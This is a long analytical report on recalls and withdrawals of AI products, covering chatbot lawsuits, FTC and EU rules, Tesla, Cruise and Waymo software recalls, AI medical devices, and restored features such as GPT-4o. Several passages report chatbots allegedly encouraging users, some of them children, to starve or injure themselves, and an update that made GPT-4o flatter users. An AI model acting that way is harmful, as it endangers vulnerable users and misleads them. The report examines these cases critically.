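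Reporters had been writing about dangerous chatbots on Character.AI since 2024, but the company had made only smaller changes in response. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) looks back on one such series of investigations. The coverage helped bring the deaths to lawmakers' attention, so it probably contributed to the pressure that led to larger changes.

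The ban's limited cost may also have influenced the company, which said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, although that figure depended on people giving their real age. The ban narrowed access to the product, which kept running for everyone else.

### Character.AI after the ban

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The companies settled with Garcia's family through mediation, so no jury considered whether the app's design was defective and no higher court reviewed the product ruling.

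Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a newly unredacted version of the state's complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves in 2025 conversations. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior in October 2026 and noted that the company had added safeguards. One reporter's tests can't rule out a failure that occurs only occasionally or after weeks of conversation, and they don't show how many children still get past the age check.

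Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, while it looked for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property. Google's 2024 deal was worth $2.7 billion, but it included hiring the founders and other key staff as well as a non-exclusive license.

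The service has stayed online. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told the court two days after the bankruptcy filing that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. They weren't yet objecting to a sale.

The bankruptcy also shows why lawsuits are a limited deterrent. In Rupp and Taylor's model, a firm that may not survive until claims arrive has less reason to recall a product. The first families to sue Character.AI settled while it was solvent, but later ones may have to compete with other creditors for its remaining assets.

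### The suicide lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI also changed its chatbot soon after a family sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The same day, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later, it promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. These controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

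On November 6, 2025, seven more suits followed in California, four of them over suicides. Many of the claims concerned GPT-4o. That April, OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help.

OpenAI made its first changes without waiting for a court to rule. Like Character.AI, it narrowed or adjusted its product instead of withdrawing it. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main business, so withdrawing it would have cost the company far more than dropping an image tool cost Meta or Google.

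The parental controls work only if parents know about them and teenagers agree to link their accounts. A change to the model would protect people even if no one in their family adjusts a setting. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, many of them adults whom parental controls don't cover.

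### The FTC's orders and subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has mostly collected information so far. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued them under its power to study industries, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report.

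In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It later demanded testimony from executives. The FTC was still gathering evidence that fall, but the investigation could lead to a lawsuit or a settlement with binding conditions. The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can more easily act against a company that overstates the safety of its products than against one that promises little.

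The FTC publicly names the companies it is studying, which puts pressure on them before it has found anything wrong. That pressure may have helped in Character.AI's case. According to the cover-up model, it could also make firms less willing to volunteer evidence of a serious harm they aren't sure about.

### When EU law requires a withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act contains a duty much closer to recall law. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to believe its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new customers, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. Article 73 requires the company to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

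Most chatbots fall outside these duties. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, along with AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The EU has also postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

If a chatbot's companion mode encouraged self-harm in some long conversations, Article 20 probably wouldn't apply. But Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If a regulator could show that the companion mode did this, the company would have to stop offering it. Under Article 79, authorities can evaluate an AI system that appears to endanger health or safety. If they find that it breaks the Act, they must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15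 working days at most.

The European Commission also supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, and has been able to enforce the rules for them since August 2, 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Withdrawing a model because of its companion mode would usually go too far, because people may also use the same model to translate documents and write software.

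### Compensation under the new EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and can't force a company to withdraw anything. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software, even software used only over the internet. Under the directive, European courts won't have to decide, as the Florida judge did, whether an app is a product. They may still have to separate the software from the information it provides, since the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

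If a defect in the companion mode injured a user, the company would be liable, and the victim would not have to prove negligence. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. In Ben-Shahar's model, these rules would raise π, the chance that harm leads to liability without a recall, so they should make companies quicker to withdraw a harmful feature.

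Article 7 of the directive, however, requires courts to consider any recall or similar safety measure when they decide whether a product was defective. According to the preamble, a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption of a defect. Victims can still make more use of a recall than they can under US evidence rule 407, which could make a company more reluctant to announce one.

A company also remains responsible for defects that arise after launch while it still controls the software, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of a safety update. Leaving the companion mode unchanged would therefore add to the company's liability. The directive would do less for someone whose photograph a stranger had altered, because a privacy violation alone doesn't qualify for compensation.

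### The case against strong mandates

A law could go further and require firms to withdraw any AI feature after a credible report of serious harm. The main objection is that firms would withdraw many safe features. Suppose 100 features attract such reports, but only 10 are harmful. Each harmful feature does $5 million of damage a year, and each of the others provides $1 million in benefits. Withdrawing all 100 would prevent $50 million in harm a year but lose $90 million in benefits. A two-week pause for testing would cost only about $3.5 million in lost benefits, but it works only if the tests can distinguish harmful features from safe ones, which is difficult when a model fails once in 100,000 requests.

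A sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who depend on a feature. Character.AI phased in its ban for teenagers over almost four weeks, first limiting them to two hours of chat a day. A strict deadline might have forced it to cut them off immediately.

Lawsuits can also cause excessive withdrawal. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expects the Garcia ruling to encourage more cases. Goldman thinks early victories could give families false hope, or lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry." Character.AI's bankruptcy gives the second concern some support, although the company also blamed operational problems, and larger developers can afford many more lawsuits.

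Official procedures are also slow compared with how quickly firms change their products. OpenAI rolled back its flattering update four days after the release began, while an EU authority can allow a firm up to 15 working days to act after the authority completes its evaluation. By the time a regulator finishes, the company may have replaced the model. The delay matters more when a firm wants to keep a feature, as xAI did with Grok's image generator, than when it is eager to drop one, as Meta was with its Instagram image function.

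Regulators may also lack the staff to judge technical evidence. Cho and colleagues cite a 2010 report that NHTSA had only 57 defect investigators for some 35,000 complaints a year, more than 600 each. An agency overseeing chatbots would need people who can test a model thousands of times and understand the results, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

A duty to report harm is easier to defend than a duty to withdraw a product. The CPSC can receive a report within 24 hours and still decide that the product needs no correction. The company supplies much of the evidence, so the regulator has less work, and customers keep a useful product while staff evaluate the danger. But the regulator must still be able to catch companies that don't report.

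## Recalls of driving software and medical AI

Recall law in the United States already covers driving software and diagnostic AI. Driving software is part of a motor vehicle, so its maker has to report safety defects to NHTSA. The FDA regulates AI as a medical device when it helps doctors read scans or make diagnoses. In both fields, a regulator can learn what went wrong, which products have the fault and whether the fix worked.

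### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot is Tesla's name for two features working together. One controls the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and the other keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road at all times and take over when necessary.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three categories.

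| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something, although an attentive driver would have had time to react | 211 |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver turned off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence in the car but did too little to keep their attention on the road.

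Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on December 12, 2023, and estimated that all of them had the defect. It called the recall voluntary, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which contains Tesla's filing, shows that the company had spent seven weeks discussing the agency's conclusions with it. Tesla decided on the recall to end the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." It decided 844 days after the investigation opened, about three times carmakers' average time to recall. The true delay may be longer, because Tesla's chronology begins with the investigation and omits when the company first learned that drivers were misusing Autopilot.

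Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update. It enlarged the warnings on some models and checked more strictly that drivers were paying attention just after they turned on Autopilot and near traffic signals off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With that setting on, accidentally overriding the steering also turned off the speed control, and the car slowed noticeably.

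By the end of March 2024, Tesla had updated 89.7% of the recalled cars. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On average, about two-thirds of the vehicles in a recall are fixed, but most recalls require a visit to a dealer.

### Completion and adequacy

A fix can reach nearly every car and still be inadequate. If cars with and without the fix are otherwise equally dangerous, the share of harm removed is roughly the completion rate multiplied by the fix's effectiveness. A new part that prevents 90% of failures removes 59% of the harm if 65.8% of owners have it installed. A software update that reaches 98.8% of cars but prevents only 10% of crashes removes just under 10%.

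NHTSA had doubts about how well Tesla's update worked. On April 25, 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, it opened a second one, called a recall query, to examine the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. They were of the same three types as before: nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of the steering.

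The agency's test center also compared cars with and without the update, with the driver-facing camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it even while driving, so a car could count as remedied with that part of the remedy switched off.

Tesla had also released other updates outside the recall, meant to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA asks why they were left out, since they seemed to address dangers it had already raised. AI companies change their models constantly, so a chatbot regulator would also often have to ask which changes are safety repairs.

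The 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. Suppose cars previously had four such crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If the updated cars then drove a billion miles on Autopilot, 40 crashes would be expected at the old rate, and 20 would mean the update had halved that rate. If they drove only 250 million miles, 10 would be expected, and 20 would mean the rate had doubled.

NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. The update reached cars over several months, so the agency could compare the two groups in the same weeks. The comparison is imperfect because owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers. Small crash counts also make the result less certain. If crashes fell from 20 to 10 over equal distances, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 5% of the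 time even if the update had no effect.

The letter contained concerns and a request for data, but no conclusion that the remedy was inadequate. Tesla's later completion reports give only the number of installations, so they can't show whether the remedy was adequate.

### What Cruise left out

NHTSA can judge a fix only if the company tells it what happened. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do so in 2023. On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

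Cruise staff met regulators the next day and tried to play a video of the crash, but they didn't mention the dragging. Cruise had intended to rely on the video to show it, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The company also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

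On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless service in every city. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

The pause removed the danger from every driverless car Cruise operated, which the software update alone might not have done. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would have about 0.3 to 3 such crashes a year. A year without one would be weak evidence that the update worked, so regulators would have to rely on simulations and staged tests.

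Three authorities penalized Cruise in 2024. California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, fined it $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required further reporting. Federal prosecutors fined it $500,000 under an agreement in which the company admitted filing a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for its parent company, General Motors. The permit suspension mattered more because it immediately stopped Cruise's driverless business in California. No US agency issues permits for chatbots, so none could suspend one in the same way.

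### Waymo and the school buses

The recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the clearest case of a completed recall that didn't end the problem. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but sometimes drove on while the bus was still signaling, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo owned every car with the fault and had updated all of them before it filed the recall. The recall was 100% complete from the first day, but the violations continued. When a firm changes a hosted AI model, completion would usually be just as immediate.

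| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| November 17, 2025 | Waymo finishes the software update |
| December 1, 2025 | A Waymo car commits another violation in Austin, Texas |
| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | More incidents involve Austin school buses |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate |

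Austin's school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year when Waymo announced the recall. The district said some, including the one on December 1, came after updates, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one car stopped briefly, then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, says it is examining the January incidents.

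NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That shows the fix was incomplete, but the update may still have helped. If Waymo cars had committed 20 violations in the 10 school weeks before an update and 30 in the 30 school weeks after, 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had halved. The number of incidents identified also depends on how many cars are operating, how many miles they drive near schools and how interested the public is in reporting violations, all of which change over time.

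Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later updates may have worked, but a car can pass a school bus without getting a citation, and schools close for much of the summer. In its query, NHTSA will have to establish how many later incidents there were and what caused them.

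### Robotaxis on closed freeways

Waymo handled a second problem more cautiously. In 2026, some of its robotaxis drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. Waymo decided on June 8 to issue a recall, began updating the cars on June 16 and began returning them to freeways on June 25, according to its filing with NHTSA.

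The restriction limited where the cars could drive. It protected people around freeway construction while engineers worked on the software, and passengers could still use the cars on other streets. A chatbot company could similarly block one kind of request, however users reach the chatbot, while it tests a fix.

But the same problem, or a similar one, returned. In late November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled by hand. Both applied to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), although another report put the number at 3,871.

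Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 times that the cars entered closed lanes. Waymo didn't yet have a final remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways. It said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The June and November faults may have different technical causes, but they pose the same danger to people working in closed lanes.

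A few days before these recalls, California's DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. As with Cruise, the state used its permit powers before the company filed its recall with NHTSA. Waymo described the recalls as a normal part of its approach to safety, but the sequence suggests the DMV's order affected at least their timing.

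### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical AI offers a larger sample. Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but doesn't have to test whether the new one improves patients' health.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 events. An event is one recall number paired with one device, so a single fault could produce several events. Recalled devices averaged three events each, but the number varied widely.

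| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recall events | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of a function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

These causes account for 180 events. The study also had a category for changes made after a device went on sale, which may cover the other two.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Few AI devices were recalled that early, however. An estimated 96.6% went through their first year without a recall, and 91.8% went five years without one.

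At the end of the study, 108 recall events (59.3%) were unresolved, 20 of them for more than three years. The FDA decides when to close a recall, so a company can't end one by announcing a fix. The count doesn't distinguish devices that remain dangerous from those whose makers haven't finished contacting hospitals or filing paperwork.

### Does clinical testing prevent recalls?

Lee and colleagues divided devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. After adjusting for specialty, year of clearance and type of company, they found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, that ratio would mean recalls for about 8% of those without it.

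Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later found a similar gap but were less certain of the reason. Their study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study, 2.6% of those with one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing.

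That gap shrank considerably once Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

Hardware made a clearer difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Equipment can overheat, break or lose its connection, so a recall of an "AI device" may have nothing to do with the AI. The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. Autopilot was also dangerous partly because drivers trusted it too much.

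A clinical study can also be too weak to catch a fault. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same 903 devices, found details of the study's design for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products faster. Listed companies may also sell more units, so more hospitals would use their devices and notice faults. A device with few users may have no recalls because nobody has found its defects.

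The 2025 study also omits software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A company that fixes a dangerous error in an ordinary update would look safer in the data than one that reports the same fix to the FDA. AI firms that quietly adjust a chatbot after a complaint leave the same gap in the evidence.

### What would carry over to chatbots and image tools

The dated filing would be the easiest part of this system to copy, since an AI firm already keeps records of its complaints and software changes. Deciding which faults require a filing would be harder. Chatbots make mistakes constantly, and a regulator that asked for a report on each would learn little. Even with cars, NHTSA doesn't pursue every fault that drivers notice. It closed an investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no apparent reason, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers," but said that closing the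 case did not mean it had found no defect existed. A rule for chatbots could begin with a short list of serious events, such as deaths, injuries and sexualized images of real people.

A recall filing also identifies the defective products. Tesla could list cars by model and production date. The equivalent for a hosted AI model would be a list of the faulty versions and every access route to them, with the number of requests each route handles. The firm has that information, as Waymo did for the cars it owned. Listing the people harmed would be harder, since many of them aren't users.

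Regulators could check some remedies much as NHTSA's test center checked Tesla's, by sending an AI system the same requests before and after a fix. This is cheaper and safer than testing cars, and thousands of attempts would show more clearly than 20 crashes whether the fix worked. The method works less well for faults that emerge only after weeks of conversation.

It would be harder to tell whether harm outside the test had fallen for a chatbot than for driving software. A crash happens at a known time and place, often with a police report, and miles driven provide a basis for comparison. Austin's school district could document violations without Waymo's help. Most chatbot conversations are private, and someone who acts on a false medical answer may never learn that it was false.

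Even a reliable count of bad outcomes may not measure the chatbot's effect. Suicide has many causes, so the number of deaths among users could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a fix. If the number of conversations about suicide falls after an update, fewer users may be in distress, or the same users may have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

Image tools are better suited to regular counts, because a sexualized picture of a real person is itself the harm, or most of it. A regulator could require a firm to report how many such images an independent reviewer finds in a random sample from each access route. If samples of 100,000 images contained 200 before a fix and 20 after, the rate would have fallen by 90%. The firm would also have to report the total number of images, since a lower rate can still mean more victims if people use the tool much more.

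## What happens after a feature is withdrawn

Within months of Waymo's first freeway recall, a similar problem occurred. Regulators hope that a recall will lead the firm to make safer products in future, as well as fix those already in use. Researchers have studied whether carmakers learn from recalls in this way.

### Do carmakers learn from recalls?

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 car makes, such as Buick and Lexus, from 1995 to 2011. They had one record per make per year, 459 in all, of which 75 had no recalls. They measured how many cars a make recalled in a year relative to its sales the year before. They then looked at the problems buyers reported in the make's new cars one year later, and at its recalls and the injuries caused by faults in its vehicles two years later.

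Vehicle makes with larger recalls went on to have fewer reported problems, injuries and recalls. An increase in recall size of one standard deviation, or about four times a make's annual sales, was followed by roughly 4 to 7 fewer injuries per million vehicles sold (the average was about 70) and 0.3 to 0.4 fewer recalls a year (the average was 7.3). These improvements are modest for such a large increase in recalls.

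Injuries could fall just because dealers had repaired the dangerous cars. The problems buyers reported are better evidence of learning, since they cover new cars of every model, including models the company had not recalled. But the improvement in reported problems explained only a small part of the fall in injuries, since accounting for it reduced the estimated effect of recalls on injuries by only 13%.

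Reliability improved more at brands with weaker reputations, which may have had more to fear from another recall. It also improved more at makes whose models shared more parts and factories, so that one lesson applied to several cars. AI firms often run many features on the same AI model, so one fix could similarly improve several features.

### Why a better year may not mean learning

An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one, even if the company learns nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a make's cars cause 70 injuries per million in a typical year, and the rate varies by chance. In a year with 100 injuries per million, the company is likely to recall a lot of cars. Even if the recall has no effect, the expected rate for the next year is still 70, and the fall of 30 would look like the result of the recall.

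Kalaignanam and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the previous year's change in their calculations. A rise of 10 injuries per million in one year tended to be followed by a fall of about 4.4 the next, whatever the size of the make's recalls. If injuries varied only by chance around a fixed average, a simple regression would give a fall of 5. Their method was more complex, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests part of the improvement would have happened anyway.

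The adjustment may not account for bad spells that last several years. A stronger test would compare car makes that had equally bad years but recalled different numbers of cars for an unrelated reason, such as a staff shortage at NHTSA.

A drop in complaints after a firm withdraws an AI feature may not be due to the withdrawal. Firms usually withdraw features when complaints are at their peak, and complaints would probably fall afterward even if the firm changed nothing, because journalists and users move on to other things.

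### Voluntary and mandated recalls

In a study of all recalls by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999, Haunschild and Rhee (2004, *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*) found that voluntary recalls reduced a carmaker's later involuntary recalls more than mandated ones did. They attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls. Firms might learn more from a recall they choose to make because they are more committed to finding the cause. The study also tested the opposite possibility, that firms learn more when a regulator forces a recall because the shock overcomes their inertia.

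However, a firm can have fewer involuntary recalls without making safer cars if it gets better at acting before the regulator does. Firms that recall voluntarily may also have been better run already. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, which examines food recalls, describes earlier findings on learning as mixed. The result is therefore a weak argument against mandates, especially since a mandated recall also protects people from a product the firm would otherwise have left in use.

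### Three AI features that came back

When a firm restores an AI feature, outsiders can see what it has changed. In December 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications had turned a BBC news alert into a false report that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025, Apple paused the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for other apps.

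Apple brought back the news summaries that September in a new version of the iPhone's software. Users now had to choose to receive them, and Apple warned that a summary could change the meaning of a headline. The warning helps readers who heed it, but neither change makes the summaries more accurate. Apple did not publish error rates for news alerts before and after the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the original fault.

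Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it took six months.

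In August 2024, Google began restoring the feature with a new image model, at first only for paying subscribers using English. The tool refused to make realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Google said it had improved its test sets and asked testers to try to provoke bad results, but it didn't publish a comparison of the old and new models on the requests that had caused the original problems.

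Microsoft's Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to launch it in June 2024, but security researchers found that an early version stored the text from these screenshots in a database that other software on the computer could read. Microsoft delayed the launch, so the flaw never reached most customers.

Microsoft changed Recall much more than Apple changed its summaries. It turned the feature off by default, encrypted the data, required users to confirm their identity before searching, and added a filter for passwords and card numbers. It also hired an outside company to try to break in. In November 2024 it released a preview to volunteers, which also let journalists test the feature. The technology site Tom's Hardware found that the filter worked on some shopping sites but missed a card number typed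 into a plain text window. Microsoft released the feature widely in April 2025.

Of the three firms, Microsoft came closest to withholding a feature until someone had tested the fix. The flaw in its feature was also the easiest of the three to check, because engineers can inspect how a program stores data but can only sample the mistakes of a language or image model.

### Replika's users after the 2023 update

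Withdrawing a feature can also hurt the people who used it. Replika is an app in which users talk to an AI companion, often as a friend or romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika added age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject."

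In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined the reaction using 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from about 23 before the update to 141 after it. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way around that date in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

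These posts can't show how many users became ill. People in distress may be more likely to post, and a word search can't distinguish a crisis from a figure of speech. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, but in 32 of those the user blamed changes to the companion.

Surveyed Replika users were strongly attached to their chatbots. In a survey of 101 users recruited through Reddit, people on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In another survey of 120 users, people expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favorite app or car, but less than losing a pet. Both surveys drew on online fan communities, so they probably overstate how attached the average user was.

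In March 2023, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions, including erotic role-play. This helped existing users while keeping the feature from new ones. Whether it also protected minors depended on the age checks.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o, the model whose overly flattering update it had rolled back in April 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after paying customers protested, Techzine reported in *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

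| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user chose GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman promises to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o in two weeks |
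| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removes the version based on ChatGPT's from its programming interface but leaves older ones |

The September change limited GPT-4o to ordinary conversations and had other models handle the ones most likely to be dangerous. But it also interrupted the conversations in which some users most wanted GPT-4o, and many objected.

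When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that newer models had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention harm. But according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, officials had said in internal meetings that the company was dropping the model partly because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain. If so, OpenAI's public explanation was incomplete, and the retirement was partly a silent withdrawal. In Ben-Shahar's model, a firm facing lawsuits has an incentive not to mention the harm. Low use may also have been a real reason for the retirement.

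After GPT-4o's retirement, developers could still use older versions of it through the programming interface. Some users had also begun building their own versions shortly before the model disappeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Building one takes more effort than choosing a model from a menu, so probably few people did it, but they may have been among the users most attached to GPT-4o.

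### Bereaved users and bereaved families

Some users grieved the loss of GPT-4o. After the first removal, a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the model to a friend and wrote that they had cried all morning. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that retiring the model could lead to suicides.

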